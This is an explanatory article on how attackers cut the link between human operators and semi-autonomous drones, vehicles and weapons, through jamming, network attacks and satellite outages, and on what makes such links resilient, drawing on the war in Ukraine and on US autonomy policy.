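# Control attacks on semi-autonomous systems: how the link between operators and AI-driven machines can be cut, and what makes it resilient

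## What is a control attack, and which machines are exposed to it?

Many machines that run on AI software are semi-autonomous, which means they do some tasks by themselves and depend on a person, the operator, for others. A drone may hold its own height and heading while a pilot decides where it goes. A driverless taxi may drive all day and then need advice about a street that the police have closed. A control attack deliberately stops the operator's direction from reaching a machine that needs it, or stops the operator from seeing what the machine is doing. The subject has grown with the war in Ukraine, where drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

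### The parts of the control link

Suppose an engineer on a river bank is inspecting a bridge with a camera drone. She is steering it with two small sticks and watching the girders on a tablet when the screen goes blank.

Tracing one command helps explain what might have happened. The engineer pushes a stick on the control station, in this case a handheld controller with a tablet clipped to it. The controller turns the movement into a digital message and sends it over the command channel, the outbound direction of the link. The message goes straight from one antenna to the other over a short distance, but over a longer one it passes through a relay or a network, such as a second radio on a hilltop, a mobile phone mast or a satellite, and the computers that connect them. The onboard receiver picks the message out of the background noise and passes it to the onboard software, which checks that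 it comes from the right controller and calculates how fast each motor must turn. As the drone moves, the return channel carries camera video, position and battery level back to the tablet, where the engineer sees the result and corrects it. This whole path, with its radios, relays, networks and software, is the control link.

She learns very little from a blank screen. The tablet may have crashed, the relay may have lost power, or the drone may be in the river. Someone may also be jamming the return channel, which means overwhelming its signal with interference, while her commands still get through. She cannot tell from the bank which of these has happened, and the drone's software can detect only whether messages are arriving at its end.

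The operator can also be several people. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone in Ukraine (a small craft that its pilot flies through video goggles) takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. If the commander is somewhere else, the connection between commander and pilot is also part of the control link. If an attacker cuts it, the pilot can still fly the drone but has no permission to strike.

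### What the term covers

"Control attack" is not a settled technical term. It is different from a "control-flow attack" in software security, which makes a program run its instructions in an order its author never intended and has nothing to do with operators. Several older terms partly overlap with "control attack", but each has a different scope.

The broadest term is counter-autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee of retired senior military, government and industry figures that advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force on it, and Armistead (2020) summarises the findings in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*. The board used the word for defeating an adversary's autonomous systems of any kind, from undersea vehicles to software in cyberspace. It found that the US government was fielding such systems but paying very little attention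 to countering other people's, with anti-drone programmes as the main exception. It also called for "counter-counter autonomy", the protection of one's own machines against such attacks. Counter-autonomy includes both shooting down a drone and fooling its software. A control attack is much narrower, and it loses its force against a machine that can manage without its operator, which is where counter-autonomy is most urgent.

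Denial of service, a term from computer security, means making a service unavailable to its rightful users, often by flooding it with traffic. A control attack can be thought of as a denial of service in which the service is a person's direction. But in most denial-of-service attacks, no machine loses its operator's direction. A shop whose website goes down, for example, loses sales. Electronic attack, a military term, is defined by its means, which is electromagnetic energy used against an enemy's equipment or people. Jamming a drone's command channel is both an electronic attack and a control attack, while jamming a radar is only an electronic attack. Cutting the cable to a control station or crashing its server is a control attack that involves no radio transmission.

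Hijacking is the attack most similar to a control attack. A hijacker directs the machine in the operator's place, typically by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a genuine one. The two attacks can occur together, since a hijacker usually has to shut the operator out. But a hijacked machine does what the attacker wants, while a machine under a control attack does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact with its operator. The two attacks also require different knowledge. Adelizzi and Koretsky (2019), in *Countering Unmanned Vehicles*, a short paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, point out that spoofing depends on a clear understanding of the vehicle's signal format. Broad-area jamming doesn't even require finding the vehicle, which is a large part of its appeal. A safeguard against hijacking, such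 as a cryptographic check on who sent a command, doesn't help if jamming stops the command from arriving.

Other attacks leave the link intact and corrupt the machine's judgement. A decoy that looks like a tank deceives the machine's sensors, and quite possibly the operator, who sees through the same camera. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, write that the model then learns subtly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. Tampering with a mission plan before departure is a form of hijacking, because whoever edits the route gives the machine an order. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of 1,899 studies on the security of unmanned vehicles, note that operators load routes and no-go boundaries over the same maintenance connections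 that technicians use for diagnostics. Operators can't detect a route change made there from an intact control link, so someone has to compare the plan with the original.

A link can also fail by accident. A hill, a long distance or a dead battery can cut it as completely as an enemy can, and the machine must cope in either case. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs American weapons of this kind, accordingly groups coding errors, human error, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys under its definition of "failure". This grouping is sensible for an engineer writing the software that takes over when contact is lost, but not for someone estimating how often that will happen. A hill blocks the signal in the same place every time, so a planner can map it, whereas an adversary can wait for the minute when the machine needs an answer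 and can follow the operator to the next channel. Peacetime reliability figures are therefore a poor guide to reliability under attack.

### How much a machine needs its operator

The harm a control attack does depends on which of the machine's decisions need a person and how long the machine can wait for each one.

A manually flown drone needs a person to control nearly everything it does, second by second. Bondar and Mande call this dependence "the tether" and consider it the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If it is cut, they write, most of them become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". This is about right for craft steered by a pilot, but Bondar and Mande extend it to every drone, ground robot and robot boat. That is too sweeping, since CSIS's own brief reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine.

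Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. It shortens the period in which a cut link makes the mission fail, because the weapon needs its operator only until the target is chosen. An attacker who breaks the link before then stops the strike, but one who breaks it later may achieve nothing. How reliably the software hits its target is a separate question. Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes). Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although an operator flew them most of the way. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators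 picked the final target groups on their screens, and drones that lost radio contact could still adjust their path, rank targets by computer vision and detonate on impact.

A driverless taxi rarely needs a person's help, and the need is seldom urgent. The car steers, brakes and keeps its distance on its own. It contacts a remote adviser when it meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a lane full of fire hoses or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way up a street, and the adviser answers a question or suggests a path. If an attacker cuts the link while the car is on an open road, the attack has no effect until the car next needs advice and has to wait. The harm then depends on where the car is standing. A taxi blocking the exit of a fire station does more harm than one stuck in a parking bay.

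At the far end of the range are machines that need no operator after launch. The clearest case is the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. Tan thinks it arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon. A more recent candidate is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as able to find, select and strike targets without an operator. Its autonomy is less certain, because Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous but also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone. A weapon that really works this way has no operator link for a control attack to cut, but it can be attacked in other ways. Adelizzi and Koretsky list jamming, spoofing and sometimes decoys as the dangers for remotely operated vehicles, and anything that targets perception and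 cognition as the danger for autonomous ones.

The same aircraft can fall at more than one point on this scale. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", a supervisor who can step in while the drone runs the mission by itself. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. A control attack prevents the strike if the operator must approve it, but if the operator only supervises, the strike goes ahead and the operator can no longer stop it. A force that changes its rules of use therefore changes its exposure to control attacks, even if the hardware stays the same.

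Exposure also depends on where the machine operates. A country flying drones over its own territory can use radio infrastructure it built in advance. Adelizzi and Koretsky argue that an adversary flying drones over American soil would need a high degree of autonomy, because the defenders could jam the communications.

### The American definitions and the dispute of 2026

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as a person chooses what to engage. A specific target group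 must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than all tanks of one model. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can fire without an order, but its operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but purely semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems are exempt from this approval. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, such as the bridge inspector's drone and the taxi.

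Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous doesn't settle whether it is open to a control attack. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, but it may have no link to lose after launch. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous, but its operator needs the link to supervise it. If an attacker cuts the link, the weapon can go on selecting targets with no one able to call it off, unless its designers have made it stop.

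On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The order started a debate over whether the definitions should cover software that directs many weapons as well as the individual weapons.

Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS brief that the existing definition depends on a function, selecting and engaging targets, and not on what a system is made of. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike performs that function across hundreds or thousands of drones. They therefore want the definition to cover "any agent" that can select and engage without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software commanding one. They cite Ukraine's battlefield system Delta, which ties together a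 force of around 400 drone types, as evidence that such software already exists. Delta is weaker evidence that the software already acts without an operator, which is the directive's only test. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of the brief, describes the software as "already selecting and engaging in the functional sense", but Bondar and Mande themselves expect it to do so without an operator "soon".

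Tan replies that the categories are sound but their edges are vague. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the text does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Despite Just Security's headline, Tan also concedes that autonomy may come to lie in the network more than in any single weapon. The scattered tanks are the more useful problem for understanding control attacks, because an operator with a working link can decide whether the swarm should pursue them, but without a link the outcome depends on how precisely the operator described the target beforehand.

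Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus instead on software that recommends targets to a commander, who still authorises the strike. They would keep this software distinct from weapons but add rules for it to the same directive, including a requirement that a named individual be accountable for each engagement. Congress was moving in that direction by June 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports planning, target development or engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, was less concerned, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his team had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology.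 A defence official told the same outlet that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". But the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that allows for weapons that select their own targets.

For control attacks, the wider definition is the better one, whether or not its advocates are right about accountability. Directing software is part of the control link. A commander gives it a goal and it turns the goal into orders for many machines, so an attacker who disables it cuts the commander off from all of them at once, even if every drone's radio still works. An inventory of weak points that starts at the individual drone will miss this. The White House memorandum already requires part of the remedy, which is assurance that no company or adversary can stop, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American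 forces depend.

### Lost position and lost sight

An attack on satellite navigation that leaves the control link alone is an attack on a sensor, not a control attack under the definition. The drone loses its position, but the engineer's commands still reach it, and she can fly it home by eye because her live picture is clear. The attacker can deceive the sensor with false navigation signals or blind it by blocking the real ones.

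An attack on satellite navigation can also be a control attack if the operator's control of the machine depends on navigation. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh class satellite navigation as a communication channel in its own right, trace how control logic depends on it, and note that other channels use it for timing. If a network synchronizes its radios by satellite time, an attack on navigation can bring down the command channel too, which makes it an indirect control attack. The same is true if onboard software refuses manual commands when it has no position. An attack counts as a control attack if it stops the operator from directing the machine, whichever signal the attacker targeted.

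Cutting only the return channel also counts as a control attack under the definition. The drone still receives and obeys every command, but directing a machine includes correcting it, and an operator who cannot see what the drone is doing cannot correct it. Similarly, the supervisor of an operator-supervised weapon would still have a working stop command but no way of knowing when to use it. The White House memorandum likewise defines controllability to include both watching what a system does and stepping in to correct it.

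The objection has some force, because an operator who has lost the return channel can still give simple orders. The engineer can tell her drone to climb, hover or come home, which may be enough for a camera drone under a bridge, but she cannot steer it between two girders. A cut return channel may also be harder for the machine's software to detect than a complete break, because commands keep arriving on schedule. If the software treats those commands as proof of contact, it will carry on with the mission and never start its lost-link routine.

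## How does jamming silence a radio link, and what makes a link harder to jam?

Jamming can cut the command channel, the return channel or both, and the attacker needs neither a password nor physical access to the machine. A receiver measures the sum of everything that reaches its antenna and has to recover the operator's message from it, so interference can disrupt the link without containing any commands.

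### Why the receiver fails

A digital radio sends each bit as one of a few signal shapes. In a simple scheme, the transmitter sends a short burst of a wave for a 1 and the same burst upside down for a 0. The receiver measures the signal in each time slot and picks the shape closest to it. Faint interference changes the measurement too little to affect the pick. As the interference grows, the receiver mistakes 1s for 0s and 0s for 1s more often, until each pick is hardly more accurate than a random guess.

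Radio designers expect some errors, so they add extra bits to every message. An error-correcting code uses these bits to repair a message in which a few bits have flipped. A checksum, a short number calculated from the content, then shows whether the repair worked. If too many bits are wrong, the checksum doesn't match and the software discards the message, so a jammed drone normally receives no commands rather than garbled ones that it might obey.

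A digital link also fails abruptly. Its error-correcting code repairs nearly all errors up to a certain error rate and almost none beyond it, so a modest rise in interference can take the link from almost perfect to useless. Analogue video, by contrast, gradually becomes snowy, which warns the pilot.

Strong interference can also stop the receiver before it reads any bits. The receiver locates the start of the bits by detecting a known pattern at the beginning of each message, so if noise hides that pattern, the rest is unreadable. The receiver's amplifier, which is built for faint signals, may also overload and distort everything that passes through it.

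### The jamming-to-signal ratio

How badly a link suffers depends on the strength of the interference compared with the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio. For a command channel in free space, with nothing in the way, it is:

**jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer's effective power ÷ operator's effective power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²**

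Both distances are measured to the machine, because the receiver is on the machine. Effective power is the power a transmitter sends in the machine's direction, including any focusing by the transmitter's antenna. The distances are squared because radio energy spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so a receiver twice as far away receives a quarter of the power.

Suppose a drone is 2 km from its operator and 4 km from a jammer with ten times the operator's effective power. (These figures are invented.) The interference reaching the drone is 10 × (2 ÷ 4)², or 2.5, times as strong as the signal. If the drone is instead 10 km from its operator and 1 km from the jammer, the ratio is 10 × (10 ÷ 1)², or 1,000. With both transmitters at the same power as before, the change in distances has made the interference 400 times stronger relative to the signal.

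Engineers usually write such ratios in decibels (dB), a scale on which every factor of ten adds 10. A ratio of 2.5 is about 4 dB, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 dB. The scale is convenient because ratios can be multiplied by adding their decibels, so a defence that weakens the interference a hundredfold lowers it by 20 dB.

For the return channel, which carries the video, the relevant distances are from the drone and the jammer to the operator's antenna. In the 10 km case, a jammer just beyond the drone is about 11 km from the operator, so it may drown out the commands without affecting the video. The return channel is still vulnerable, because a small drone transmits with little power and video needs far more data than commands do. K-State Libraries' *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter on drone communications, therefore goes too far in treating jamming as a concern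 for the command channel alone.

The formula is less accurate over real terrain, where hills and buildings block signals, and signals near the ground fade faster than the square law predicts. A drone high in the air may have a clear line to a jammer while trees screen it from its operator. The formula also assumes that the receiver's antenna is equally sensitive toward the operator and the jammer, and that all of the jammer's power falls within the receiver's channel. Several of the defences below make one of these assumptions false.

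### Spread spectrum and frequency hopping

K-State Libraries define a link's anti-jam margin as the amount of jamming it can withstand before its performance becomes unacceptable. If the drone's receiver needs a signal ten times as strong as the interference, both unprotected links in the example fail, even the one where the drone is only 2 km from its operator.

Spread spectrum is the standard way to raise the margin. The transmitter uses a code, which the receiver also has, to spread the message across a much wider band than it requires. In the direct-sequence form, the transmitter might replace each bit with 100 very short pulses, some of them flipped according to the code. The receiver flips the same pulses back, so that all 100 pulses of the wanted signal have the same sign, and adds them up. The signal's amplitude grows a hundredfold and its power ten-thousandfold. The interference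 doesn't follow the code, so its contributions partly cancel and its power grows only about a hundredfold. The ratio of signal power to interference power therefore rises by a factor of about 100, or 20 dB.

That is enough for the 2 km link. The ratio drops from 4 dB to −16 dB, so the signal is now 40 times as strong as the interference, and the receiver needs it to be only ten times as strong. For the 10 km link, the ratio drops from 30 dB to 10 dB. The interference is still ten times as strong as the signal, and the link is 20 dB short of working. With these figures, the link works only while the drone is closer to its operator than to the jammer.

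Frequency hopping gives similar protection. The radio changes channel many times a second, in an order shared only by the two ends of the link. If a jammer concentrates on a few channels, it disrupts only the messages sent on them, and the error-correcting code can often recover the lost data. To cover every channel, the jammer has to divide its power among them. With 100 channels, each gets a hundredth of the power, which again gives the link a 20 dB advantage.

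*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) rates both methods highly suitable for small drones because they need little computing power and little extra equipment. However, they use up radio spectrum, and small civilian drones mostly share theirs with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices. Sharifi and colleagues note that even a moderately powerful jammer can cause heavy losses on such crowded bands.

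The gain also shrinks against a jammer that adapts. The 20 dB figure assumes a jammer that transmits noise regardless of what the operator is sending. Sharifi and colleagues describe reactive jammers, which transmit only when they detect traffic, making them harder to notice, and adaptive jammers, which can track a hopping pattern. Faster hopping helps because interference has no effect if it arrives after the radio has left the channel, but it requires tighter timing between the two ends of the link.

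Moving a link to a different part of the spectrum works only while the other side's equipment doesn't cover that part. The OECD's *Taiwan's Drone Defense System Fails to Counter New AI-Enabled Drones*, a July 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded that Taiwan's military counter-drone system did not cover the bands that new Chinese drones use. Taiwan's authorities were already planning an upgrade.

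### Sending less

The gain from spreading is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. If the bandwidth stays the same and the operator sends a tenth as many bits per second, each bit can have a code ten times as long, which adds 10 dB of gain. Sending a hundredth as many bits adds 20 dB, which is the amount the 10 km link lacked.

Commands still work at a hundredth of the data rate, because stick positions or a new waypoint take up very little data and an order such as "come home" takes up almost none. Live video would be reduced to a tiny picture or an occasional still. A designer can therefore protect the command channel much more strongly than the return channel.

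K-State Libraries warn that data requirements can reduce the anti-jam margin, and that restoring it is far harder and more expensive once the design is finished. Sacrificing margin is tempting because everyone who tests a drone sees the sharper picture, while the lost margin becomes apparent only when someone jams the link.

### Antennas that favour one direction

An ordinary drone antenna receives about equally well from all sides, which suits an aircraft that keeps turning but lets in jamming from any direction. A directional antenna is more sensitive in one direction. If the operator's antenna points at the drone, it strengthens the command signal reaching the drone without a more powerful transmitter, and it makes the operator's receiver less sensitive to interference from the sides. A person or a motor must keep the antenna pointed at the drone as it moves.

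Null steering uses several small antennas side by side. A jammer's signal reaches each one at a slightly different moment, and the receiver can shift and combine the copies so that they cancel. This creates a null, a direction from which the receiver picks up almost nothing. The operator's signal comes from another direction and reaches the antennas with different delays, so it does not cancel. The receiver has to update the null continually as the aircraft turns, and the number of jammers it can cancel is at most one fewer than the number of antennas. If the jammer and the operator are in the same direction, the null blocks both signals.

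The antennas in an array need space between them, and each needs its own receiving circuit. Sharifi and colleagues judge the arrays too bulky and power-hungry for small drones. Larger aircraft have more room, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), a companion survey on electric air taxis, recommends antenna arrays, spread spectrum and a second, separate radio path for the control link. With a small drone, the operator can still use an antenna on the ground that the drone couldn't carry. This strengthens the command signal and makes the video harder to jam, but it doesn't stop the drone's own receiver from picking up the jammer.

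### More power, and what it gives away

Increasing the transmitter's power also lowers the ratio, but the operator would need 100 times the power to close the 20 dB gap on the 10 km link. Sharifi and colleagues consider extra power a temporary help at best for a small drone, because its battery and amplifier are limited. A ground station with a generator can increase its power further, but so can a jammer on a truck.

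The extra power also makes the operator easier to locate, so using it to overcome a jammer may save the drone but lose the control station. Radio waves travel past the drone and off to the sides, and anyone with suitable receivers can work out which direction they come from. By the same square law, a transmitter with 100 times the power is detectable at ten times the distance. K-State Libraries point out that the ground station is the easiest part of the system to find, because it usually stays in one place for long periods, and that the danger grows the longer it transmits.

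Other defences reduce this exposure. Direct-sequence spreading distributes the signal's power so thinly across the band that a listener without the code may not distinguish it from background noise. A directional antenna sends less energy towards listeners off to the side. According to K-State Libraries, operators can also transmit only when they have a command to send and place the antenna away from themselves. However, occasional transmission does not suit a pilot who flies by hand, because that pilot needs steady contact to send commands all the time.

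A jammer is at least as exposed, since it has to transmit strongly to work at all.

### Relays and light beams

A relay shortens the operator's distance in the formula instead of raising the power. In the 10 km case, suppose a second drone hovers 1 km from the first and repeats the operator's commands with the same power and the same 20 dB of protection. The relay is as close to the first drone as the jammer is, so the link just works.

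However, the jammer can also reach the relay's receiver. If the jammer is 1 km beyond the drone, it is 2 km from the relay, while the operator is 9 km away. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the relay is 10 × (9 ÷ 2)², or about 23 dB, and the equipment tolerates only 10 dB. Each receiver has to be at least as close to the previous transmitter as it is to the jammer. With identical equipment, that takes a chain of three relays, spaced more closely as they approach the jammer. The operator then has to keep four aircraft flying instead of one, and every relay adds some delay and another point of failure. A bigger relay aircraft with a null-steering antenna could reduce the number of relays needed. Sharifi and colleagues consider relaying effective where drones already work in fleets, which is also where extra aircraft are least expensive to add.

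Laser links through open air don't use radio. The beam is so narrow that an attacker has to get into it, or very near it, to interfere, and a listener off to one side detects little. The two ends must stay precisely aimed at each other with a clear line between them, so fog, smoke or a tree can cut the link. Lasers therefore suit a mast, a large aircraft or a satellite better than a small drone that tilts with every manoeuvre.

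### Defences that learn, and the missing benchmark

Researchers have also tried to make the radio respond to the jammer. Some of the work reviewed by Sharifi and colleagues uses game theory to choose the link's next move, assuming that the jammer will respond to it. Other work uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to allocate channels and power among relays. Machine-learning detectors are meant to recognise interference from its pattern. A detector can prompt the radio to change channel or lower its data rate in time, though it doesn't restore the link itself. Small drones have little computing power to run such a detector.

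It is hard to tell how much protection these methods add. Sharifi and colleagues found no standard benchmark for anti-jamming on small drones. Studies assume different jammers and radio conditions and measure success differently, so their reported gains can't be compared. The game-theoretic results come from models of a control link. To find out which of two radios is harder to jam, a buyer has to test both against the same jammers, including one that adapts, because a radio that does well against steady noise may do badly against a jammer that follows it.

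### The fibre-optic drone

The most successful answer to jamming in Ukraine has been to replace the radio link with a cable. The drone carries a spool of optical fibre thinner than a fishing line and unwinds it in flight. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and video back to the operator. The link has no radio receiver for a jammer to overwhelm, so the jamming-to-signal ratio no longer matters.

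Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, lists other advantages of these drones. The picture stays sharp all the way to the target, which helps the pilot tell a real vehicle from an inflatable decoy. The drones can fly into tunnels, into trenches and behind thick walls, where a radio signal would fade. Many can operate close together without interfering with each other's signals, and they emit so little radio energy that detectors used to find control links tend to miss them.

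Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, an analysis for the Atlantic Council, dates this to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and depended on a single supply route from Sumy to Sudzha. Over seven months, the drones helped make that route unusable, and Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did. It is unclear how much of that difference was due to the cable and how much to having only one road, and conditions in Kursk were probably as favourable as they could have been for the new weapon. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* (2025) puts the first combat use that Ukrainian troops recorded slightly later, in autumn 2024, across the border in the Sumy region. A few fibre-optic drones can also restore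 the links of many radio-controlled ones by knocking out jammers, and the article reports that Russian crews have used them for this purpose.

Ukraine took about a year to catch up on fibre-optic drones. In August 2025, its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, still conceded that Russia led in their number and range (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Ukrainian firms were already producing their own by then, and according to Sutea the authorities approved more than 80 designs within months. Late in 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that nearly a third of the first 100,000 drones delivered through a new online marketplace, where units choose their own, were fibre-optic.

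The numbers then rose quickly. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 the army had received more than 92 percent as many again, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026). That is roughly three times the monthly rate of 2025. In Ukraine's National Guard, fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones in use by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The share may be different in the rest of Ukraine's forces.

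The range of fiber-optic drones has also grown. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, lists recorded ranges of 5, 10 and 20 km, and up to 40 or 50. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reports that the Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones released footage in December 2025 of what it said were strikes at up to 50 km. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) gave the same upper figure in April, by which time the Lebanese group Hezbollah was adopting the weapon. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, November 2026) reported that a Chinese manufacturer was offering reels of 70, 80 and 100 km in Russia, but this doesn't show that a drone can carry such a reel to its full length and still hit a target.

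### What the cable costs

A longer cable needs a bigger spool, which reduces the payload the drone can carry and makes it slower and clumsier. Braszko adds that the trailing line catches the air and pulls on the drone, more so as it lengthens, so pilots need special training. A drone at speed can lay its cable through a forest without snagging, but it is much more likely to break the line when it circles an object. It can also cut the line with its own propeller. If the line breaks, the operator loses control of the drone, just as with jamming.

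The fibre-optic cable also stays on the ground after a flight. It glints in sunlight, and several strands leading back to one spot show an observer where the pilots work. Although the crew can't be found by radio direction-finding, it still has to move regularly to avoid being located, much like a crew that transmits.

No one has found a simple countermeasure. Sutea lists physical barriers, radar, acoustic sensors, experimental AI detection and, as a last resort, shotguns. The detection methods only give warning. Barriers and shotguns act on the aircraft rather than its link, so they have to stop each drone separately, whereas one jammer can affect every radio-controlled drone within its reach.

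The price of fibre may restrain these drones more than any of this. DroneXL (2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone operator in May who said that a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to about $2,500, or $50 per kilometre. That is close to the roughly $45 that the Chinese manufacturer was asking in Russia in November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reported in November that a research representative of the Ukrainian drone maker BlueBird Tech had described a tenfold price rise. Ukraine is bidding for Chinese fibre against both Russia and companies building AI data centres. According to the American Ceramic Society, data centres took less than 5 percent of the world's fibre in 2024 and will probably take 30 percent by 2027. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* observed in May that cable was once a cheap way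 to beat jamming and that each flight now costs more.

Cable guidance has spread despite high prices. On 19 November 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that Russia had stepped up its use of cable-guided Molniya attack drones on several parts of the front. He called them hard to detect and impossible to stop by electronic means, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). His statement came little more than two years after the fighting in Kursk. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), published in June, described how jamming had also pushed Ukraine towards terminal guidance in that period. Because jamming changes this quickly, a radio bought to resist current jammers can't be relied on a year later.

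The University of Georgia's 2026 commentary *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons* argues that the AI-driven aircraft, boats and ground vehicles military planners want all rely on secure communication with the people who command them, and that the war casts doubt on whether they will have it. The doubt is strongest for machines that need live video and constant steering, and cable won't work for all of them. It suits one-way drones, and Braszko reports that crews also use it for ground robots, but nobody has a way to reel the used fibre back in. A driverless taxi in traffic or a patrol boat that circles a harbour for days still needs a wireless link.

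## Do satellites and backup channels remove the single point of failure?

A driverless taxi or a harbour patrol boat can't trail a cable, but it can reach its operator through someone else's satellite or mobile network. A satellite terminal's antenna points at the sky, so it picks up little from a jammer on the ground nearby. On a mobile network, the machine only has to reach the nearest mast. In both cases, the operator's distance from the machine no longer affects how easily the link can be jammed, and the operator can sit in another country. Ukraine's forces came to rely on thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly because the terminals resisted jamming, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*.

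A satellite link lengthens the chain of equipment between the operator and the machine, and every part has to work. A command may go from the control station to a cloud server that checks the operator's login, then to the provider's core network (the computers that control which terminals can connect and where their traffic goes), then to a ground station, up to a satellite and down to the machine. If five parts each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole path works 0.999⁵, or 99.5 percent, of the time, so it is down about five times as often as any one part. A mobile network has a similar chain, since a mast needs electricity, a connection to the rest of the network and a core network that can identify the machine's SIM card.

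Most of these parts belong to companies that the operator doesn't control, and each part serves many customers. A jammer affects the links within its reach, while a fault in a core network can affect every link the company provides. An attack or a programming mistake may cause such a fault, and the company may also decide to stop the service. Each of these three problems needs a different remedy.

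### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, provides broadband across Europe. Attackers disrupted its network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic shortly after 03:00 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over about 45 minutes and did not reconnect. The attackers had broken into the part of the ground network that technicians use to manage customers' equipment. From there they sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

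The attack on Viasat's network hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat found no sign of damage to the satellite. Neither better protection against jamming nor encrypting the radio signal would have helped, because the harmful commands came from the network's own management system. A boundary inside the network confined the attack to one section for household customers, so the government and mobile users whom Viasat served directly on the same satellite kept their connections.

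The best-documented machines to lose their satellite link were wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reports that the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power, and Enercon said in a statement carried by the trade site Evwind that they would run in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. A turbine can adjust to changes in the wind without an operator, but it still needs its service team when a fault occurs.

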